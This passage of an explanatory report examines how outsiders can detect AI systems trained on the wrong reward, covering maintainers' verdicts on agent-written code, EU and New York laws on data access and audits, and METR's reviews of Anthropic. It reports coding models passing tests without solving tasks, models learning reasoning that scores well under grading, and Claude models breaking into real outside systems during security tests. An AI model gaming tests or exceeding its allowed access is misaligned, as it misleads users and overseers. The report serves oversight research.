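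AI models have learned to satisfy tests without solving the task, and users of coding agents reported this behaviour after release. Developers can make tests harder to exploit by hiding them from the agent, but the code with six copies of the price list would still get full reward. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that open-source contributors often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works.

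### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed

All code that passes the tests earns the same reward, so an investigator can apply the equal-score test by asking independent reviewers how good that code is. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's code.

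Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four usable. Problems with testing, documentation and formatting were about as common among the 11 submissions that had failed. If this pattern holds in general, rewarding agents for passing tests does little to discourage poor documentation or formatting, but four submissions are too few to establish the pattern.

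In a larger study, METR (2026) had four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. Maintainers decide what goes into a project's code. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that scores solutions by running tests, and most of the AI patches had passed those tests. METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

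METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model scores 50% if maintainers would merge its patches for 34% of the tasks. On this scale, the models' merge scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The human patches had an advantage because their authors could revise them after feedback before the original merge, while each model had one attempt. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

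The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the problem. More thorough tests could catch much of the damage and many of the failures. Poor quality is harder to test for, and training it away would probably require a different reward.

The reasons patches weren't mergeable changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Claude 4 Opus produced few additional mergeable patches, although many patches that would have failed the tests with earlier models now fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

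Over the whole period, merge scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only the best models available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The gap was large, but METR's data can't show whether it was growing. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

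Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a newer benchmark, FrontierCode, in June 2026. Its merge criteria also come from maintainers, more than 20 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest tasks, at 13.4%, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post. That score covers only the hardest tasks, so it can't be compared with METR's or used to estimate how the gap has changed.

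### Merge rates in public projects

Public code repositories provide outcome data on a far larger scale. On GitHub, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request. Maintainers can comment on it or ask for revisions, and then merge or close it. The project's history later shows whether anyone rewrote the code, reverted it (undid the change) or fixed a bug in it.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in 116,211 repositories by August 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 33,596 of these from repositories with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. An earlier study, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), compared 7,122 agent pull requests with about 6,600 human ones in repositories with at least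 500 stars.

| Who wrote the pull request | Merged, over 100 stars | Merged, at least 500 stars | Merged share of decided requests, at least 500 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | no data | 76.8% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 65.3% | 75% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 51.4% | 71% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 52.5% | 62% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 48.9% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 38.2% | 54% |

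The last column divides accepted requests by accepted plus rejected ones. This leaves out about 30% of Copilot's requests and 7% of the human ones, presumably because they were still open. Copilot has the lowest merge rate if these count as failures, but a higher one than Devin if they are left out. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) counted only closed requests and found that projects merged 76.8% of the agents' and 82.8% of the humans'. Codex wrote most of the agent requests in this dataset, so the agents' average mainly reflects Codex.

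Merge rates also varied by task. In the larger sample, projects merged 84% of the agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their attempts to make software faster. In the more popular repositories, Codex and Claude Code had higher merge rates for documentation than human developers.

But a merge isn't always an independent judgement, because the developer who launched the agent sometimes merges its work too. Russo's *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 58% of merged agent requests were merged within six minutes. Agent requests were also about three times as likely as human ones to be merged within two minutes with no review or comment on record. In the sample of *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, the share of agent requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the human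 rate.

The receiving project also matters more for agents than for people. Russo compared both in the same 280 repositories and found that the variance in typical waiting times between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agent requests as for human ones. Rejections also varied more between repositories for agent requests. An agent's overall merge rate therefore depends partly on which projects its users work on.

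### What happens to the code after merging

A project can merge code that later proves faulty, so some researchers follow it for months. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They compared agent and human code using the hazard ratio

HR = h_agent(t) / h_human(t),

where h(t) is the rate at which later changes alter or delete lines that have survived for a time t after merging. A ratio above 1 means that agent lines change sooner.

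The ratio for changes of any kind was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there was no clear difference. The ratio for corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the humans'. The estimate for reverts alone was too imprecise to interpret. An automated scanner found 1.51 times as many serious security weaknesses per line in new agent code as in human code. Agent code needed more upkeep, relative to human code, in projects that merged more requests without review.

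The result for corrective changes depends on knowing why someone changed a line. Xia and Miller classified most changes with rules based on file types and keywords, and used a language model for unclear cases. Their classifications agreed closely with one author's labels for 100 changes. But *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied the same design to other data and found that the result for corrective changes depended on how the changes were classified. It also found that keyword rules agreed with human labels much less than language models did (a kappa of 0.38 against about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

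Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the survival analysis on 854,139 lines of code. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. Code from Devin, which works more independently, appeared to change sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. After the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, only three comparisons still showed this, no more than would be expected by chance. The extra bug fixes that Xia and Miller found are therefore plausible evidence of lower quality, but not conclusive.

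Even perfect classification would leave some ambiguity. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that maintainers may revert sound code because they have redesigned the program. Code can also survive because nobody uses it.

### Wrong reward or lack of skill

The recorded reasons for rejection give only limited support to the idea that low merge rates show developers have trained agents on the wrong reward. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests from agents, of which 562 were still available. In 228 cases no person had engaged with the request, and in 142 it duplicated other work. Another 99 had failed the project's automated tests or builds. A reward for passing tests would already penalise many of those failures, so they are not evidence against it. Only 34 requests failed mainly because the code was otherwise incorrect or incomplete. Some of the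 abandoned requests may also have contained poor code, but we can't tell how many from the records.

Differences in the tasks could explain low merge rates too. Bug fixes made up about 40% of Copilot's requests but only about 20% of Codex's, and projects reject bug fixes more often than documentation. But with Codex's mix of tasks and its own merge rate for each type, Copilot would still have had an overall merge rate of about 43%. Task type therefore explains almost none of the difference between the two agents. Difficulty within each type might explain more, since a bug fix can mean correcting one character or redesigning a database.

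Reviewers may also be biased against AI. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, while the other three agents use the account of the developer who launched them. Copilot and Devin had the lowest merge rates. Bias could explain this, but developers may also give them different work. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the strongest predictors of merging for both humans and agents.

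Comparing pull requests from the same developers reduces this problem. Watanabe and colleagues did this for Claude Code, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that projects still merged its requests less often than those the same developers had written themselves. That comparison rules out differences in the developers' reputations as the cause, but not a dislike of AI code. METR's study is better evidence on bias because it concealed who had written the patches. Some maintainers may still have guessed, but bias is unlikely to explain every rejection because some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem they were meant to fix.

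Weak prompts are a more serious alternative explanation. A developer who asks for a bug fix may not mention the project's rules on naming or documentation. METR thinks better prompts could resolve many of the quality problems it found. An investigator could test this by giving the same model the same tasks twice, once with the original request and once with the project's standards added. If maintainers accepted far more patches the second time, the model already had the skill to write them. The poor results the first time could then have come from training that never rewarded good style, or from a request that left out rules the model couldn't have known.

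If the main problem is lack of skill, test scores and maintainers' verdicts should improve together as models become more capable. If the problem is a wrong reward, further training could raise the pass rate while the share of passing code that maintainers accept stays flat or falls. The change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus somewhat fits the second pattern, but the change to Claude 4.5 Sonnet does not. Anthropic may have altered its rewards between these models, so we can't tell from comparing them which explanation is right.

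A developer could separate them with an experiment. It would train two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same length of time, rewarding one copy only for passing tests and the other for passing tests and satisfying maintainers. Both copies would then attempt new tasks with identical prompts, and maintainers would review the results without knowing which copy had written them. Let T = 1 if a patch passes the tests and Q = 1 if the maintainers would merge it. On the tasks that both copies pass, the developer would compare

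P(Q = 1 | T = 1, rewarded for tests only) with P(Q = 1 | T = 1, rewarded for tests and verdicts).

If the second figure were clearly higher, that would show that the test-only reward had lowered quality, since nothing else differed. If both figures were equally low, lack of skill would be the more likely cause, although the maintainers' verdicts might also have had too little weight in the reward. Outsiders could run the experiment on a model with downloadable weights. The result would show whether a test-only reward can cause the problem, but not whether it did so in Codex or Claude.

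### What public records leave out

Public repositories don't contain the reward used to train a coding agent. They also leave out most of companies' own software, which is kept in private repositories and may follow different standards from open-source projects. The human comparison group may also include AI-written code, because programmers can paste it in without leaving a trace.

AIDev identifies the agent behind a pull request but not the model version, so a change in an agent's merge rate might come from a new model, new users or different projects. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap with 635,886 public sessions from GitHub's cloud agent platform. The logs include prompts, the commands the agent ran and failed attempts, which would help researchers distinguish poor instructions from poor work. But nearly all the sessions come from Copilot, a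 quarter don't record the model, and the dataset excludes agents that developers run on their own computers.

The public record is also becoming less complete as agents become more common. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026. Some projects now restrict or refuse outside contributions, and when a project turns pull requests off, its later decisions about agent code no longer appear in merge data. Some developers review code in a conversation with the agent, so a researcher who looks only at the pull request would wrongly conclude that nobody had checked it.

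## Laws that give outsiders data or require monitoring

Most of the outsiders in the cases above depended on someone's cooperation. A hospital shared its records with Obermeyer's team, and the tax researchers had colleagues at the Treasury. Researchers who studied social media feeds had no such partner and never saw the platforms' scores. Three laws partly replace voluntary cooperation with legal duties. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms. The EU's AI Act will require companies to monitor their own high-risk AI systems. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outside audit of hiring tools.

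An equal-score test needs the system's scores, independent outcome data, and a way to match the two for each case. None of the three laws guarantees all of this.

| | Scores | Independent outcomes | Link between them | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40 | On request | Whatever the platform holds, plus researchers' own surveys | Possible | Approved researchers |
| AI Act | Perhaps, in logs | Whatever the provider collects | Up to the provider | The provider, and regulators on request |
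| Local Law 144 | Yes | None | None | The auditor; the public sees group ratios |

### Research access under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

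Article 40, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, lets researchers request non-public data to study those risks or to assess what a company has done about them. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

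Researchers apply to a regulator rather than to the platform. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. Ireland's coordinator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). An approved applicant becomes a "vetted researcher" for that one project, and the coordinator sends the platform a formal request for the data.

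Researchers were first able to use this route in late October 2025, when the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) took effect. The regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include each user's history of posts seen and responses to them, data used to personalise recommendations, and A/B test results.

Access of this kind could fill the main gap that browser extensions leave. Suppose a university team surveys 3,000 consenting European users of X about 20 posts each has recently seen, asking whether they wanted to see posts like them. The team then requests X's engagement scores for those 60,000 posts and matches them to the answers. At each score s, it compares

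P(wanted | score = s, political post) with P(wanted | score = s, other post).

The team would also have to check that X's engagement predictions were equally accurate for both kinds of post. The regulation allows researchers to combine the platform's data with data from elsewhere, which is partly why platforms should not restrict the researchers' analytical tools.

The study's purpose could be a bigger obstacle, because showing people posts they don't want is not in itself a systemic risk. The team would have to connect the ranking to civic discourse, well-being or another risk in the law. That should be easy if the ranking promotes political hostility, as Twitter's did in the audit by Milli and colleagues, but harder if it only annoys users.

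Outsiders could also request internal evidence like Facebook's tests and user surveys from 2018, but they would first have to guess that such results existed. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine*, reports that Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS said in a conference talk that the catalogues were "underdeveloped and highly superficial" so far.

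### The first requests and refusals

A team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar applied on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including internal moderation guidelines and posts that users had reported. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the Irish regulator refused the application the following February because it failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority.

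Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they treated the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security staff. But two of the three researchers had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, so less experienced researchers are likely to struggle too. In Ireland, a refused applicant has 14 days to ask for a review, under the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009).

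Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Bruns reported that coordinators still had not approved any requests.

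Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. AlgorithmWatch had announced only that it had requested access, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken the request for an approval. It is unclear whether anyone obtained data later in 2026.

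The early record shows little about how useful the data will be, because the first applicants wrote their requests before regulators had published much guidance. The procedure will remain slow. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide, the platform then has 15 days to seek changes, and the coordinator has another 15 to respond. Mediation, if the platform asks for it and the coordinator agrees, can add a further 65 working days. A disputed request could last nearly eight months even if everyone met the deadlines. Platforms can also use Irish appeal routes to argue that a researcher isn't entitled to any data, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

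### Enforcement on public data

Since 2023, a separate rule in Article 40 has covered data that anyone can see on a platform. Researchers apply directly to the company, and those at non-profit organisations are also eligible. According to figures reported by Bruns, X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters.

The Commission found that X had broken this rule through narrow eligibility criteria, slow reviews, tight quotas and a ban on scraping (automated copying of web pages). Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the decision also bars platforms from using prices to restrict research. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave it six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). The maximum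 fine for breaking the DSA is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Researchers can also sue to enforce the rule themselves. Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* describes a ruling against X that confirmed researchers can sue for public data in the country where they are based. This data would help them track what publishers and politicians post after a ranking changes. But public posts don't show what scores the platform gave them or who saw them, so they are not enough for an equal-score test.

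### Whether chatbots fall within the DSA

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

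The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, but much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the ordinary chat function as well, because the law covers a service's "related systems". Nobody has yet tested this argument.

If it succeeds, researchers could try to request results like those of the A/B tests that preceded the flattering GPT-4o update. Harm to mental well-being is one of the systemic risks the law covers, so research into it would be a valid purpose for a request. Researchers could also ask for thumbs-up ratings and match them to later surveys of consenting users. It is less clear whether they could get the reward scores that outputs received during training, because these are not among the regulation's examples of data, though the list is open-ended. The DSA probably doesn't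 cover coding agents, which are neither search engines nor online platforms.

### What the AI Act requires companies to record

The AI Act regulates AI mainly according to its use. The uses it classifies as high-risk include hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products can also be high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. In the hospital case, Optum would be the provider and the hospital would be the deployer.

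Several duties in the EU AI Act are directly relevant to finding wrong objectives. Under Article 10, providers must examine their assumptions about what their data are "supposed to measure and represent". Developers often make these assumptions without noticing. Providers must also state in the technical documentation what the system is "designed to optimise for", and describe its intended purpose in an EU database, most of which is public. For a score like Impact Pro, a regulator could compare the two statements and ask why a tool for finding patients who need care predicts their costs. The comparison would not prove that the target was wrong, but it would give the regulator a specific discrepancy to investigate.

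The Act's provisions on outcome data are harder to find. High-risk systems must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act doesn't generally require these logs to contain every score. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months might be long enough for a sepsis alarm, but the hospital score predicted costs over a year and the liver score predicted survival over five years. If a company deleted the scores after six months, nobody could later match them to those outcomes.

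Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, which may come from deployers or other sources, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 72 alone doesn't specify which outcome to measure. A provider in Optum's position could therefore track how accurately its software predicted cost, never compare illness among patients with equal scores, and find nothing wrong. A provider that took Article 10 seriously would look further.

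The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to regulators, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Incident reports suit failures that someone can recognise in a single case, but a hospital's decision to pass over one sick patient may look reasonable. Researchers found the hospital score's error only by comparing thousands of patients, so an incident report could only have come after the discovery.

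Regulators can obtain the documentation and the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system. They can also ask for source code if other ways of checking compliance haven't been enough. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation and ask for tests. Academics have no comparable right, and the Act doesn't require companies to publish their monitoring results. A regulator could run the equal-score test, but it would have to gather outcomes from deployers because the training data and documentation wouldn't normally contain them.

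Many of the systems in the earlier cases would not be high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ranking social media posts or writing code, and according to its preamble, tools that tax authorities use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement tools. A sepsis alarm could be high-risk if it qualifies as a medical device.

The high-risk duties have not yet begun. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them. The duties for listed uses, such as hiring, were delayed 16 months to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products were delayed 12 months to August 2, 2028.

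Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties. They must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. This documentation, too, must describe what the model is designed to optimise for, so it would include a reward based on users' ratings. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can investigate further, including by testing a model itself. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training content, and learns about rewards mostly when a developer chooses to publish or makes a voluntary commitment.

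### New York's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

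The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For each group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 20% of men and 18% of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9. For tools that only score applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no ratio at which a tool fails.

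This method would have made the hospital risk score appear to favour Black patients, when it actually disadvantaged them. Black patients were over-represented among the highest scores, so white patients would have had an impact ratio of about 0.65. A tool that chose job applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1, even though it would be useless for hiring.

Comparing selection rates works better when the disparity itself signals a problem. For example, it would have revealed the gap in American tax audits, but not whether unpaid tax explained the gap.

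An auditor looking for a wrong target in a hiring tool would need to know how people performed after they were hired. Suppose that among employees the tool scored 70, 80% of the women and 60% of the men did well in their first year. The tool may then be underrating women, even if it selects both sexes at the same rate. Supervisors' reviews are an imperfect measure of performance, and the employer has none for the applicants it rejected (the selective labels problem). The employer could still make the comparison among the people it hired, but the law doesn't require it to.

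Even the limited audits may often not happen. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 cases of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

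These figures are evidence that the city was missing problems, but they don't give the share of all employers breaking the law, because the violations were only potential and the 32 companies may not be typical. According to a statement from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), one reason the city missed problems was that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. When an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has no tool to audit.

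The Comptroller also criticised how the department handled complaints and how little it investigated on its own initiative. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

### Privacy, trade secrets, gaming and cost

Matching scores to outcomes requires detailed records about people, sometimes including their health or politics. Under the DSA, a coordinator can require researchers to work inside a secure computer system that logs what they do and limits what they can copy. This protects users, but Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to forbid researchers from sharing the data outside their team, which would make findings harder to check. Platforms argued that researchers might handle the data carelessly, but Bruns reports that the same companies regularly sell such data.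 The AI Act avoids much of the privacy problem by leaving the records with companies and regulators. Under Local Law 144, only group figures are published, and auditors may leave very small groups out of the ratios.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A platform can object to a DSA request if sharing the data would create significant risks to its security or confidential information, but it must propose another way to meet the request. Commercial interests can justify stricter conditions on access but not an automatic refusal. Regulators who receive documents under the AI Act must keep them confidential, and New York's audit summaries need not explain how a tool works. Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to an equal-score test than to publishing a model. Obermeyer's team, for example, found the error in the hospital score without seeing the software's code.

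People may game a system once they know how it works, which is why the IRS limited what the tax researchers could publish. Article 40 lets regulators impose similar confidentiality conditions, though researchers must still publish their results. A finding that equal scores correspond to unequal outcomes usually reveals little about how to get a better score. Operators can also game a test. For example, an employer could adjust its hiring tool until every group had an impact ratio near 1 while leaving the wrong target in place. Operators would find it harder to manipulate outcomes that someone else had collected.

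The laws divide the expense and work differently. Under the DSA, platforms pay for any mediation, but researchers must prepare a separate application for each platform, and most requests end up with the Irish regulator. The AI Act puts most of the work on providers, and its postponement gives them more time. In New York, employers or the companies that sell the tools usually pay for the audits. Adding job performance to an audit would slow it, because the auditor would have to wait until new employees had worked long enough to be judged. If an employer already reviews its staff every year, much of the extra work would be keeping the tool's original score for each person.

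## What AI developers have let outside reviewers see

Outside researchers have no clear legal right to see the reward scores that an AI model's outputs received in training, so they depend on what developers agree to share. The best-documented example from 2026 is METR's review of several of Anthropic's safety claims. METR, the organisation behind the study of code maintainers' verdicts, published details of what it could see.

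OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins by comparing the rewards for outputs that contained the word with the rewards for outputs that didn't. To run the same check at another company, a reviewer would need to know how the developer defined the reward and what score it gave each output. To find out whether the reward had harmed users, the reviewer would also need records of what happened after release, such as whether the model's advice proved correct. Reviewers should pick the cases themselves, because a sample chosen by the developer might not contain the fault. They also need permission to publish their findings.

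### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic issued a report on the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. One section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers don't want. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

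The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable of causing such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

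Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording but none of their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the processes used to train these models were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also discloses some training mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists several, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and exposing models' written reasoning to grading. The second is close to a reward error. If a grader scores the reasoning as well as the answer, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and staff who read it to check on the model will learn less. Reviewers who have only the report can assess only the mistakes that the company noticed and wrote down.

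### The November assessment of research speed

METR had far more access for its second project, in which it estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they also saw training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They did not ask to try those models and were not given the chance, and Anthropic could decline individual data requests.

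METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

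This finding is limited to "well-specified tasks", which matters because METR's earlier study found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. A benchmark index could therefore rise faster than the work's usefulness to people.

The private data showed that a public statement was misleading. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models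 might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to report that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently.

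These accounts describe no outcome data from deployed use. Benchmark scores measure performance on set tasks, and figures on AI use don't establish whether the work was good. METR was studying research speed, so it had little reason to ask for users' outcomes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came somewhat closer, because the evidence it considered included the observed behaviour of deployed models. Such observations can show that a chatbot flattered a user by praising their business plan, but not whether the user later lost money on the plan.

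### A review team inside the company

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

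This arrangement could let reviewers see what training rewards. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed it in September, he wrote that such evaluators should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. They can hardly assess a training process without knowing what it rewards. But it is unclear whether the team can see the scores of individual outputs or match them to events after release.

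Anthropic keeps enough training records for a serious search. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Staff found the first three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity.

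The fourth case suggests that preparing records for an outsider can expose errors before the outsider has read anything. The numbers also show why reviewers need search tools as well as random samples. Suppose a reward error affected one in every 10,000 of those transcripts, or about 48,100 in total. In a random sample of n transcripts, the probability of finding no examples is

P(none) = (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

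which is 37% for n = 10,000 and 0.7% for n = 50,000. A targeted search finds rare faults more cheaply, but only if the reviewer already has some idea what to look for. A random sample also shows how common a fault is.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the company and no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared the plan to the way supervisors sometimes work inside banks, but METR lacks the legal authority that bank supervisors have.

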